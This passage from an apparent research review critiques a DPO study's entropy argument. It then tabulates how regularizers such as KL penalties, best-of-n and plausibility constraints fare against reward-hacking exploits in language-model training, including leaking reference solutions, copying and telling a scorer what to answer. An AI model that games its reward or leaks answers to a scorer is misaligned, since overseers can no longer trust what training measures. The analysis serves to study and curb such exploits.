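The proposed explanation is that cautious training makes a model's answers less varied, which pushes them into areas where the reward models are unreliable. But the three DPO models had almost the same entropy, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the paper's proof that a higher β lowers entropy ends with an inequality that implies the opposite. The most cautious model's answers were also closer to the reward models' training data, although the reward models disagreed slightly more about them.

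A fairer test would keep the second-stage penalty fixed, repeat each run several times and report both rewards on their original scales. Until someone does this, the study is not a reason to prefer a smaller β. The expectation that cautious training helps later is also untested. Neither stage of the experiment optimized a log ratio as its online reward.

### Regularizers and exploits compared

Several predictions in the final table follow from how each exploit works. A model rarely writes "the reference solution says" before training, so a penalty for diverging from the original model should discourage leaked phrases. A plausibility constraint should do little against copying, because each word is likely once the copy has started. It also fails against leakage when the teacher has the solution in its prompt, because the leaked phrase is plausible to the teacher. In the self-distillation experiments,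 training only on the teacher's most likely token caused the most leakage. If an information-gain reward rises because the model gets worse at predicting text without a thought, a likelihood term on that prediction should directly counteract the decline.

In the table, "tested" means researchers tried the method on a log ratio or a probability derived from one. "Tested elsewhere" means the evidence comes only from separately trained reward models. "Predicted" means the answer comes from the formulas or from indirect evidence. Dullness includes generic phrases, and leakage includes telling a scorer what to answer.

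| Regularizer | Rare tokens | Dullness | Copying | Length | Worsening baseline | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Tested elsewhere: helps | Predicted: worsens | Predicted: helps if strong | Tested: helps | Unknown | Predicted: helps |
| Chi-squared penalty | Tested elsewhere: helps | Predicted: worsens if strong | Predicted: helps | Predicted: helps | Unknown | Predicted: helps |
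| Bounded reward | Tested: helps | Unknown | Tested: fails | Tested elsewhere: mixed | Predicted: helps | Tested: fails |
| Added likelihood term | Predicted: weak | Unknown | Predicted: weak | Unknown | Predicted: helps | Predicted: weak |
| Best-of-n | Predicted: helps if n is small | Tested: mixed | Tested: helps | Predicted: helps | Predicted: prevents it | Unknown |
| Plausibility constraint | Tested: helps | Predicted: worsens | Predicted: weak | Unknown | Unknown | Tested: fails |
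| Length normalization | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Tested: unclear | Unknown | Unknown |
| Lagged baseline | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Tested: unclear | Unknown |
| Continual updating of the reward | Predicted: helps | Predicted: fails | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| CREDIT's correction | Predicted: worsens | Tested: helps slightly | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
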